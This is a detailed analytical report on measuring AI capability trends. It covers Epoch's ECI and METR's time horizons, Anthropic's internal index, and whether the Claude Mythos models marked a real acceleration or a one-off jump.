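Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year. Epoch AI calculated these rates from the index as it stood on 1 September 2026 by fitting one straight line to 13 reasoning models and another to 10 non-reasoning models, all of which set a record for their group on release. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the reasoning line runs from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

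Reasoning models brought a jump in scores as well as faster growth. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of growth at the old rate. By the end of February 2025, the gap had widened from 4.7 to 8.3 points.

Individual models' scores are much less certain than the trend line makes them look. GPT-5.5 Pro, which held the record in April 2026, scored 161.7 with a 90% interval of 159.0 to 164.9, a range equal to five months of progress at the current rate. Several models also set records by very small margins, with o3-pro beating o3 by less than half a point and GPT-5 Pro beating GPT-5 by 0.3. Keeping only record-holders tends to select models whose scores are too high by chance. This affects the line's height more than its slope, as long as the errors stay about the same size.

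To judge whether a new model departs from the trend, Epoch calculates a range for the next record score. It refits the trend on 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the usual scatter of models around the line. For 12 November 2026, the line gives 168.0 and the 90% range is 164.5 to 174.1. A new record could therefore be five or six points above the line, or about five months' progress, without clearly departing from the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, near the top of this range, but Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that it was just one data point.

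### How the estimate has moved

Epoch fits all the scores together, so a model's ECI can change when other models take new tests. In the December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026 the order had reversed, with GPT-5.2 at 153.3 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1. Changes of this size barely affect a trend over several years, but they can change which model holds a record.

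The choice of period and of the line's shape has mattered more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used data up to December 2025 and found somewhat different rates:

| | Data to December 2025 | Data to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First model included | December 2021 | March 2023 |
| Shape of the trend | One line with a bend | Two separate lines |
| Date of the change | April 2024 | September 2024, with the first reasoning models |
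| Points a year before | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Points a year after | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 2.2 |

The 90% interval for the earlier slope ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, so the two results don't conflict. The evidence for a bend was good but not overwhelming. Across 2,000 resampled versions of the frontier, the bent line scored better than a straight one 90% of the time on AIC, a standard test that penalises extra parameters, and about 80% of the time on BIC, a stricter one.

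Part of the difference in the early rate probably comes from the starting date. In the longer dataset, the best score rose by 7 points in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newer analysis begins with GPT-4, so it omits that year. Claude 3 Opus set the next record almost a year after GPT-4, by just 0.3 points.

A trend line with a bend has to stay connected, so if progress jumped in September 2024, the line could only approximate the jump by bending earlier and climbing more steeply. That would help explain why the earlier analysis dated the change to April 2024, several months before o1-preview, with a 90% interval that ended in August. It may also explain part of the higher rate afterwards.

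The slope ratio is even more sensitive to which non-reasoning models are included. Five of the ten models used for the newer line came out after o1-mini and scored below it or below later reasoning models, so they set records only among non-reasoning models. A straight line through the other five rises by 2.3 points a year, which would raise the slope ratio to about 6. But the non-reasoning records climb by about 10 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-4.5, so the figure of 6 averages a slow period and a much faster one. The change of pace may be noise, because there are few models and most have intervals several points wide. However, it is close to the bend the earlier analysis found, which suggests that something other than reasoning was already speeding up progress by mid-2024.

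In the LessWrong discussion of the index's launch, a commenter objected that Epoch had left out models from before 2023. The commenter argued that if Epoch couldn't extend the index backwards through older, saturated benchmarks, there was little evidence that it could extend it forwards once the current ones were saturated. The December 2025 analysis partly addressed this by adding models back to December 2021, some with as few as three scores. The rankings hardly changed, and the largest move was Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 97th to 102nd. However, several of the added models had very wide intervals, so the test is better evidence that the newer scores are stable than that the older ones are accurate.

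### The April 2026 test for acceleration

A line with one bend can beat a single straight line even if progress has been speeding up smoothly all along. In April 2026 Epoch AI therefore compared eight possible curves, where y is the capability measure and t is the time in years:

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate straight lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models |
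| Piecewise line | a straight line with one break, or none if the data don't justify it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

The hyperbola is the most dramatic of these, since it reaches infinity at the date t₀.

Epoch fitted the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML. The ECI and METR's measure both depend on many kinds of test, while Epoch used the two new indices to look at narrower skills.

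A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a simple one, so Epoch used expanding-window validation to judge how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and checked its predictions for later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and checked them again, continuing until no later models remained. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the six months after each cut-off.

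Epoch also varied the data, running the comparison on record-setting models, the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two daily versions of the frontier. One daily version drew straight lines between records so that a developer would not appear to progress faster just by releasing models more often. To see which curves were close to the best, Epoch checked whether leaving out single observations, or short stretches of the daily data, would change which curve ranked first.

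The ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the main conclusions held in all four versions of the data. Across the three measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by growth two to three times as fast. But for any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. This uncertainty matters little for a six-month forecast, but over several years two straight lines and a hyperbola give very different predictions.

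Epoch also knew where a split was likely to help before it tested one, because it had already reported faster progress around the arrival of reasoning models. No validation on the same data could remove this weakness in the comparison.

A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML. The benchmark's restrictive conditions may explain this, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results for models from before the reasoning era, too little to detect a moderate change reliably. The result is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration, though it is consistent with a limitation of the other three measures, which lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on these fields, and computers can check answers in them automatically, which makes them easy targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch warned that progress may not have sped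 up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

### METR's time horizon

METR's curve has an advantage over the ECI: its unit means something outside the test results. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software and AI research, and then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the success rates, which has roughly the form

probability of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

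Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula closely resembles the one behind the ECI, but it uses human working time instead of a difficulty inferred from other models' scores, so METR needs no anchor models.

In the METR data that Epoch AI used for its earlier analysis, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September 2024, o3 reached 91 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 reached 110 minutes that July. The horizon doubled every 3.5 months from o1-preview to o3, and every 4.3 months from o1-preview to Grok 4. Epoch found that growth in the logarithm of the horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. This acceleration was smaller than the one in the ECI and came half a year later.

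The ECI gives a similar doubling time. If 5 points correspond to one doubling, growth of 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. This agreement is only limited confirmation, because Epoch derived the conversion by comparing the two measures over much the same period, but it does show that the relation stayed fairly stable as the data grew.

Estimates for single models vary widely here too. METR's range was 46 to 163 minutes for o3 and 48 to 232 minutes for Grok 4. The top of Grok 4's range is nearly five times the bottom, a gap of more than two doublings, or nine or ten months of progress. A single horizon estimate is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is ahead of the trend.

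Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues more broadly that METR's curve, and projections of it from ECI scores, greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can do. The essay uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's curve would predict. This comparison covers only four months at one company, but Naam's explanation is close to Epoch's own warning that tests a computer can grade favour tidy tasks, while real work is messier. If that is right, METR's curve can accurately record progress on its tasks and still be a poor guide to how much of an employee's job a model can take over.

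Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn of a more immediate problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November: these AI R&D capabilities are also becoming harder to measure in the strongest models. One reason is that METR needs enough tasks on which a model often fails to locate its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond all of them, and METR has to extend the curve to find it.

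Suppose the longest tasks take a person 16 hours, METR has 20 of them, and a model completes 16. If β is 0.6 and the curve passes through that success rate at 16 hours, the horizon is 79 hours. One more success would raise it to 119 hours, and one fewer would lower it to 57. A single task can move the estimate by about half a doubling, even if β is known exactly. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one, or else estimate how long they would take.

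The ECI has the same kind of ceiling, although Epoch can raise it by adding any harder benchmark with scores for enough public models. For the AECI, Anthropic can also use tests it has never published.

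## Anthropic's internal index and the Claude Mythos Preview result

Anthropic introduced the AECI in April 2026 to check whether its progress was speeding up. The first results appeared in its report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners for defensive security work because it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before.

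A ratio of that size mattered under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic therefore had to judge whether its pace had really doubled and, if so, whether AI was the cause. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason, which did not come from the index, was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers.

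### How Anthropic built the index

Anthropic computes the AECI with a modified copy of Epoch's code, using the same formula to estimate models' abilities from test scores. It fitted the index to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and to hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Each configuration of a model counts as a separate model, so a Claude model tested with and without written reasoning counts twice.

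Anthropic fitted the internal and public scores together so that all the benchmarks would share a single difficulty scale. But only a few tests and models connect the two sets of scores. Each link requires Anthropic to run a public benchmark itself or run an outside model on its internal tests. Because these links are sparse, Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. A day after publishing the results, it revised the naming to distinguish the two indices.

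The weak link between the internal and public tests hurts comparisons between companies most. If the fit makes Anthropic's internal tests look 3 points too hard, Claude models that depend on those tests will look too strong beside OpenAI's, but the gaps among those Claude models will stay about the same. The error could distort Anthropic's own trend line if older Claude models were scored mainly on public tests and newer ones mainly on internal tests.

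Mythos Preview's own score is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure the model precisely. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the middle 95% of the results. It called the resulting error bars "quite large". For comparison, the 95% interval that Anthropic later gave for Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, was 157.3 to 165.4, or about seven months of progress at the pace before Mythos Preview.

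Refitting on subsets shows how much a score depends on which of Anthropic's benchmarks are included, but not how it would change with tests that Anthropic does not track. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. To avoid choosing tests to suit the result, it used only capability benchmarks that it already tracked regularly, but it acknowledged that this list also has a selection effect.

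### The slope ratio

To measure its pace, Anthropic took the highest-scoring configuration of each Claude model and kept only the models that had beaten all earlier ones. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at one of these models, the breakpoint, and calculated the ratio of their slopes. It did this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint.

The LessWrong essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes for two of the breakpoints, in AECI points a year:

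| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio at the remaining breakpoint lies between these two.

The slopes before the break are almost identical, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later line. With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after it, so the later line runs from the old trend in early February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, up to Mythos Preview's score in early April. With the break at Opus 4.5, the later line is less steep because it starts earlier and also has to fit Opus 4.6, which was close to the old trend.

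A short formula makes the effect clear. Let b be the slope of the earlier line, T the time from the breakpoint to the new model, and d the new model's height above the earlier line extended to its release date. If the new model is the only one after the breakpoint, the later line has to climb an extra d points in time T, so

slope ratio = 1 + d / (b·T)

Suppose a model scores 6 points above a trend line that rises 14 points a year. The ratio is 3.6 if the breakpoint is two months before the model's release, 1.9 if it is six months before, and 1.4 if it is a year before, even though the model is equally far above the trend in all three cases. A figure like 4.28 therefore depends as much on the two months between releases as on the model.

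Anthropic tested the result in two ways. It removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio changed much. It also refitted the whole index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time. The second test matters because the break at Mythos Preview would mean little if every new Claude model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out.

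Anthropic says in its description of the method that the removals confirmed the ratio was relatively stable, but concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Both statements can be true if the bend was always upward but varied in size. In that case, the evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend is much stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

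### Opus 4.7 and the size of the lead

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 and leading models from OpenAI and Google on several key benchmarks but fell short of Mythos Preview.

In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic used a simpler measure than the slope ratio. A reader quoted the passage in the comments on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the eight record-setting Claude models up to Opus 4.6, which gave a slope of about 13.6 points a year, and measured how far each new model was above it:

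| Model | Points above the line | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.8 | about 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | about 1 month |

Dividing Mythos Preview's 5.8-point lead by the slope of 13.6 points per year gives a lead of 0.43 years, or 5.1 months. Anthropic considered Opus 4.7's lead to be within the error bars of the old trend.

By these figures, Opus 4.7 is about 4.5 points below Mythos Preview, after allowing for the nine days between the two models. In May, Anthropic estimated both models again on a smaller set of 11 evaluations, and the gap was 4.2 points. The gap seems fairly stable, though this is only a modest check because the tests overlap and Anthropic made both estimates.

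The lead in months is more practical than the slope ratio because it needs no breakpoint, and it also changes less with the release date. Using the figures from the Opus 4.7 card and counting two months from Opus 4.6, the formula above gives Mythos Preview a slope ratio of about 3.6. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the ratio would have fallen to 2.4, and the lead would have shrunk from about five months to about four.

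That calculation gives 3.6, whereas the first card gave 4.28. A known correction between the two cards does not explain the difference. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch, the first card accidentally gave the anchor score of 130 to a later model that shares the name of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card.

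The mistake probably stretched the scale. On the corrected scale, the later Sonnet (often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet) scored 133. If Anthropic also fixed GPT-5 at 150, as Epoch does, the mistake stretched 17 points of progress to 20. A slope of 13.6 would then have appeared as 16.0, close to the 15.7 in the first card. But stretching the scale does not change the ratio between two slopes. The rest of the difference presumably comes from refitted scores, a different choice of tests or different dates.

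*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* multiplies the two months between the releases by 4.28 to get 8.6 months of progress. That total includes the two months of progress expected at the normal rate, so the lead is 6.6 months. The lead of about five months comes from the later card's figures, which show that Anthropic made about seven months of progress in two.

To convert the extra points into time horizons, the statistical consultant read the scores off Anthropic's chart and fitted them to METR's time horizons. The fit was very close, with an R² above 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. It predicted a 50% time horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview and 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7, a difference of slightly more than one doubling. At an 80% success rate, the predictions were 5.5 and 2.6 hours.

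*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview at a 50% success rate. It started from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and added 8.6 months of progress at one doubling every three months. The two estimates differ by more than a factor of two, mainly because one relies on the steepest slope ratio and the other on the score itself. METR could not have decided between them at the time because the longest task in its test suite took people 30 hours, and very few took more than 16.

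### Why Anthropic credited human research

A slope ratio shows that progress sped up but not why. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI assistance had not doubled its pace.

Anthropic says it knows where the gains came from. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that they made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time, which were from an earlier and less capable generation.

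This explanation is plausible, but it is also the claim outsiders are least able to check. Anthropic withheld the details of the research as sensitive and conceded that its most direct evidence was the hardest to substantiate in public. It gave some external reviewers more detail, but the results it published from outside testers cover what the model can do, not whether its account of the advances is right, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's account. Interviews are also limited as evidence, because people may not remember how much an AI system contributed to months of work, and asking about known advances cannot reveal the effect of many small improvements that nobody singled out.

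Anthropic also pointed out that the slope is a backward-looking measure. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and nobody had yet seen what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. This is a good reason not to treat the jump as evidence of what Mythos Preview can do for research, but it doesn't rule out that earlier models caused the jump.

Anthropic's technical employees also reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, taking the geometric mean of their estimates. Anthropic argued that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of 2, because research also needs compute. A team that thinks of four times as many ideas still has to test the promising ones at scale with the same number of chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of around 40×,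 roughly ten times what employees reported.

That estimate depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Suppose progress rises as a constant power of productivity:

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^ε

If a 40-fold gain in productivity only doubles the pace of progress, ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which implies an ε of about 0.40. At that value, a productivity gain of only about 5.6-fold would double the pace of progress, and that is not far above what staff reported.

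The two estimates lead to very different expectations, and Anthropic did not publish enough for anyone to choose between them. The fourfold figure is also uncertain because it came from an informal poll on Anthropic's internal Slack, with 130 responses from people who chose to take part. They picked from a list of options, and the question's example of a 1.25× uplift may have influenced them. Anthropic warned against treating such quick reactions as reliable. The poll also covered only work on core team projects, not other tasks such as planning and coordinating research.

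Anthropic's remaining reason came from checking staff's claims about the model. In the first weeks of internal use, several people reported that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had checked only the positive claims, so it could have found contributions that staff had exaggerated but not ones they had missed.

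Together, these reasons make it unlikely that Mythos Preview had already doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. They are weaker evidence about how much earlier models contributed to the jump, and they don't establish whether the jump will last. A human discovery can produce a single gain or start a line of work that yields gains for years, and Anthropic said it did not know whether the new trend would continue.

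### A larger model

Many outsiders thought Mythos Preview was ahead mainly because it was bigger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses leaked information that placed it in a new tier of Anthropic models, Capybara, larger and more capable than the Opus models. Moving up a size class would give the company a one-time jump in capability, unless it kept making its models larger at an unusually fast pace.

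Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, fits this explanation well because it was almost exactly on the old trend line. If Anthropic had found a method that improved models of every size, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it could use its extra size, and that the difference between the two models gave a rough measure of how much the larger size helped.

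A larger model and an advance by human researchers are compatible explanations. Researchers may have worked out how to train a larger model well, or found a method that helps only at large scale. In either case, a smaller Opus model would gain little. Opus 4.7 may also have missed the advance because Anthropic had already settled much of its training.

Another possibility is that Opus 4.7 did benefit. One commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might have distilled it from Mythos Preview, training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. If so, Opus 4.7 might have been below the trend line without distillation, and its place on the line would hide a slowdown in the Opus series. No public evidence settles whether Anthropic did this.

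The case that extra compute explains the jump is weaker than the case for extra size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that a training run of about 10^27 FLOP would roughly match Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute. A run of that size would explain the jump only if Anthropic's earlier models had used less compute than the trend. Sam McCandlish later said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which makes such a large run seem less likely, although Mythos Preview could have been an exception.

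### Chance and the choice of tests

Mythos Preview is a single point with wide error bars, measured against a line through eight others. Part of its lead could easily be luck in the choice of benchmarks or the timing of the release. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the jump as a likely outlier.

The lead is less likely to be entirely luck, because other tests also showed a large improvement. In one evaluation Anthropic reported, outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution required five key insights. It rediscovered four of them, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered only two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, implement and test those four. They also warned that the problem suited AI because it was unusually well defined and easy to check.

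Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also found a lead in cybersecurity. It used a version of the ECI that contains only cybersecurity tests, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. This result does not depend on Anthropic's index, but it covers a field where Mythos Preview was known for its strength, so it is consistent with a smaller lead in general ability.

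Dating Mythos Preview by its announcement may understate its lead. Anthropic made an early version available to its staff on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* suggests that Anthropic probably evaluated it after a longer delay than its other models. The trend line rises by about 1.6 points in six weeks, so dating the model to 24 February would increase its lead from 5.8 to about 7.4 points. But other models also spend time in internal use before release, so a fair correction would count only the extra delay. It would also have to account for improvements made during those six weeks, since Anthropic announced a later version.

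### The start of a faster trend

The strongest interpretation of the slope ratio is that progress has sped up by that factor and will continue at the new pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* applies a speedup of about 3×, near the middle of Anthropic's range, to METR's time horizon, which would then double every month instead of every three months. Starting from 87 hours in April, the horizon would pass 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The author thought this unlikely and included it to show what a lasting change would mean.

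The projection treats the ratio as a measured growth rate, but the ratio depends on the breakpoint. After a level jump, the ratio would fall back towards 1. It could stay at 4.28 only if Anthropic kept producing leads like Mythos Preview's every few months.

Opus 4.7's place on the trend line is weak evidence that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research, though some readers took it as a sign of this. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for only seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out, which left little time for it to influence the new model.

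The next releases did not show a second jump of the same kind. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5's abilities in automated AI research were on the expected trend line. Opus 4.8 had stayed on the old AECI trend in May, but in July Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above it, at about the same level as Mythos 5. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further change of slope, though it called the picture inconclusive. Opus 5's score weakens the simplest version of the size explanation, because the gain was no longer confined to the Mythos models.

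Anthropic's heavy use of its own tests raises a further doubt. The company may improve its models most on the skills those tests measure, even without training on them. Its index would then rise faster than the same models' scores on tests that others chose.

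## The same Claude models on Epoch's public index

Epoch AI scores Claude models without using any of Anthropic's private tests. If those tests favour Anthropic's own models, the AECI should rise faster than the same models' public scores. If the jump at Mythos Preview was real, a similar jump should appear in Epoch's figures once Anthropic released a model of that class to everyone.

### Two slopes that nearly match

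The AECI of Anthropic's best model rose by 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The frontier line that Epoch AI fits to record-setting reasoning models rises by about 14 points a year. This seems, at first sight, to be good evidence that the private measure tracks the public one.

The agreement between the two indices is weaker evidence than it looks. They use the same formula, nearly the same code and much of the same public data, so an error in any of these would probably affect both. The anchors may also force some agreement. If Anthropic uses the same two anchor models as Epoch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both indices must place those models exactly 20 points apart, whatever tests each index includes.

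Anthropic's line also covers only its own models, while Epoch's covers the best model from any company. A company that was always 4 points behind the leader would have the same slope as the frontier without ever setting a record. The match therefore mostly shows that Anthropic kept pace with its rivals, and is weak evidence of how well the AECI measures capability.

A fairer comparison uses the same company's models on both indices. On Epoch's index, eight Claude models in a row set a company record, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Opus 4.6. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 14.3 points a year, or 14.0 if it starts one model earlier, with Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic also fitted its own line to eight record-setting models, though not necessarily the same eight. Anthropic's progress before Mythos Preview evidently did not look faster on its private tests than on Epoch's public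 index.

Scores for single models agree less closely. Six of the models for which Anthropic has disclosed AECI scores also appear in Epoch's September 2026 data, besides the anchor at 130:

| Model | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version for the ECI) | 127 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 133 | 134.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 | 141.8 |
| o1 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
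| o3 | 149 | 147.1 |

No model's score differs by more than 2 points between the two indices, a closer match than Anthropic's warning about comparing the scales might suggest. But errors in opposite directions add up when comparing two models. o3 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 9 points on the AECI but by only 5.3 on the ECI. That difference of nearly 4 points is large compared with Mythos Preview's 5.8-point lead over Anthropic's old trend.

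### Fable 5 and the Mythos models

Epoch's September data include no Mythos model. The nearest substitute is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026. *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* describes it as a deliberately constrained version of the Mythos system. If a user asks about hacking or bioweapons, Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic has kept the pairing in later versions and says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on Fable.

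Fable 5's counterpart is Mythos 5, a stronger model than the Mythos Preview that Anthropic announced in April, so Fable 5's public score is not a delayed score for Mythos Preview. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi reports that Opus 4.8 scored 34% on RiemannBench, a test of research-level mathematics, while Mythos Preview scored 43% and Mythos 5 scored 55%.

The safeguards could also push Fable 5's score below Mythos 5's. On ProgramBench, a programming test, Fable's safety classifiers blocked the tasks altogether. But the overall effect seems small. Epoch gives Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos 5 on the AECI is 157.3 to 165.4. The two intervals overlap almost completely, even though Epoch's index uses public tests and the AECI uses mostly private ones.

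### A jump for Anthropic but not for the frontier

Opus 4.6 scored 154.98 on the public index in February and Fable 5 scored 162.48 in June. That gain of 7.5 points in four months is a rate of 22 points a year, well above Anthropic's earlier pace. Most of the gain came after Opus 4.8, which scored 157.73 twelve days before Fable 5.

But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached 161.71 in April. Fable 5 raised Anthropic's record by almost 5 points and the overall record by less than 1 point.

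The table compares each Claude model with Epoch's frontier trend and with the line through the public scores of the eight Claude models up to Opus 4.6, extended to later dates.

| Model | Released | ECI | Against the frontier trend | Against the Claude trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | −1.9 | +2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | −4.1 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 144.4 | −5.6 | −1.6 |
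| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | −5.2 | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | −4.3 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | −2.2 | +1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | −3.9 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | −3.8 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | −2.1 | +1.7 |

The last column looks much like Anthropic's internal result. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are almost exactly on the old Claude trend, and Fable 5 is 4.4 points above it, a lead of nearly four months. None of the eight earlier models was more than 2.1 points from the trend. The later Opus 5 is also above it, as it was on the AECI. This is the best outside support for the view that the Mythos class was a real step up for Anthropic, because Epoch used none of the private tests. The evidence is still limited, because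 Fable 5's interval is more than 6 points wide and its lower end is only about a point above the trend.

The change in the frontier column is smaller. For more than a year Anthropic's best models were about 2 to 6 points below the frontier trend, and Fable 5 matched it. No Claude model had held the overall record since September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

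### The catch-up explanation

In the spring of 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI and might simply have caught up. If so, a company can beat its own trend for a while without the whole field speeding up.

If the explanation is right, the frontier should have stayed near its trend while Anthropic jumped, and it did. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the trend line and Fable 5 was 0.5 above it. They were this close partly because Epoch used both models to fit the line. A line fitted to only the other 11 record-setting models rises by 13.4 points a year. GPT-5.5 Pro is 2.3 points above that line and Fable 5 is 1.4 above it. These deviations are still ordinary, because Epoch's 90% range for a new record extends almost 5 points above the trend.

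Catching up should also end once the gap has closed. Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend. They were not. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July, about 2 points below the trend, and Opus 5 was a similar distance below it later that month. No model in Epoch's data to 1 September scored higher than Fable 5, although the trend had reached about 165 by then.

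So the catch-up explanation fits the public data well up to September, but it doesn't explain how Anthropic closed the gap. Todd thought that chance or catching up was one of the two most likely explanations. The other was an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring future gains forward but which Anthropic could not keep repeating. Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Both explanations could be true, since a company could catch up by training a much bigger model.

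Anthropic may also have been less far behind in the areas it cared about most. Todd's best guess was that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks (long tasks that a model carries out by itself), while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's index. Epoch's later scores for separate fields make this plausible. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1:

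| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ECI | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering only | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2 points overall and scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but Fable 5.1 leads by 3 points on software engineering. Switching from the overall score to the software engineering score therefore moves the gap by 5 points, nearly as much as Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's old trend. An index with many coding tests could have shown Anthropic pulling ahead while a broader one showed it drawing level.

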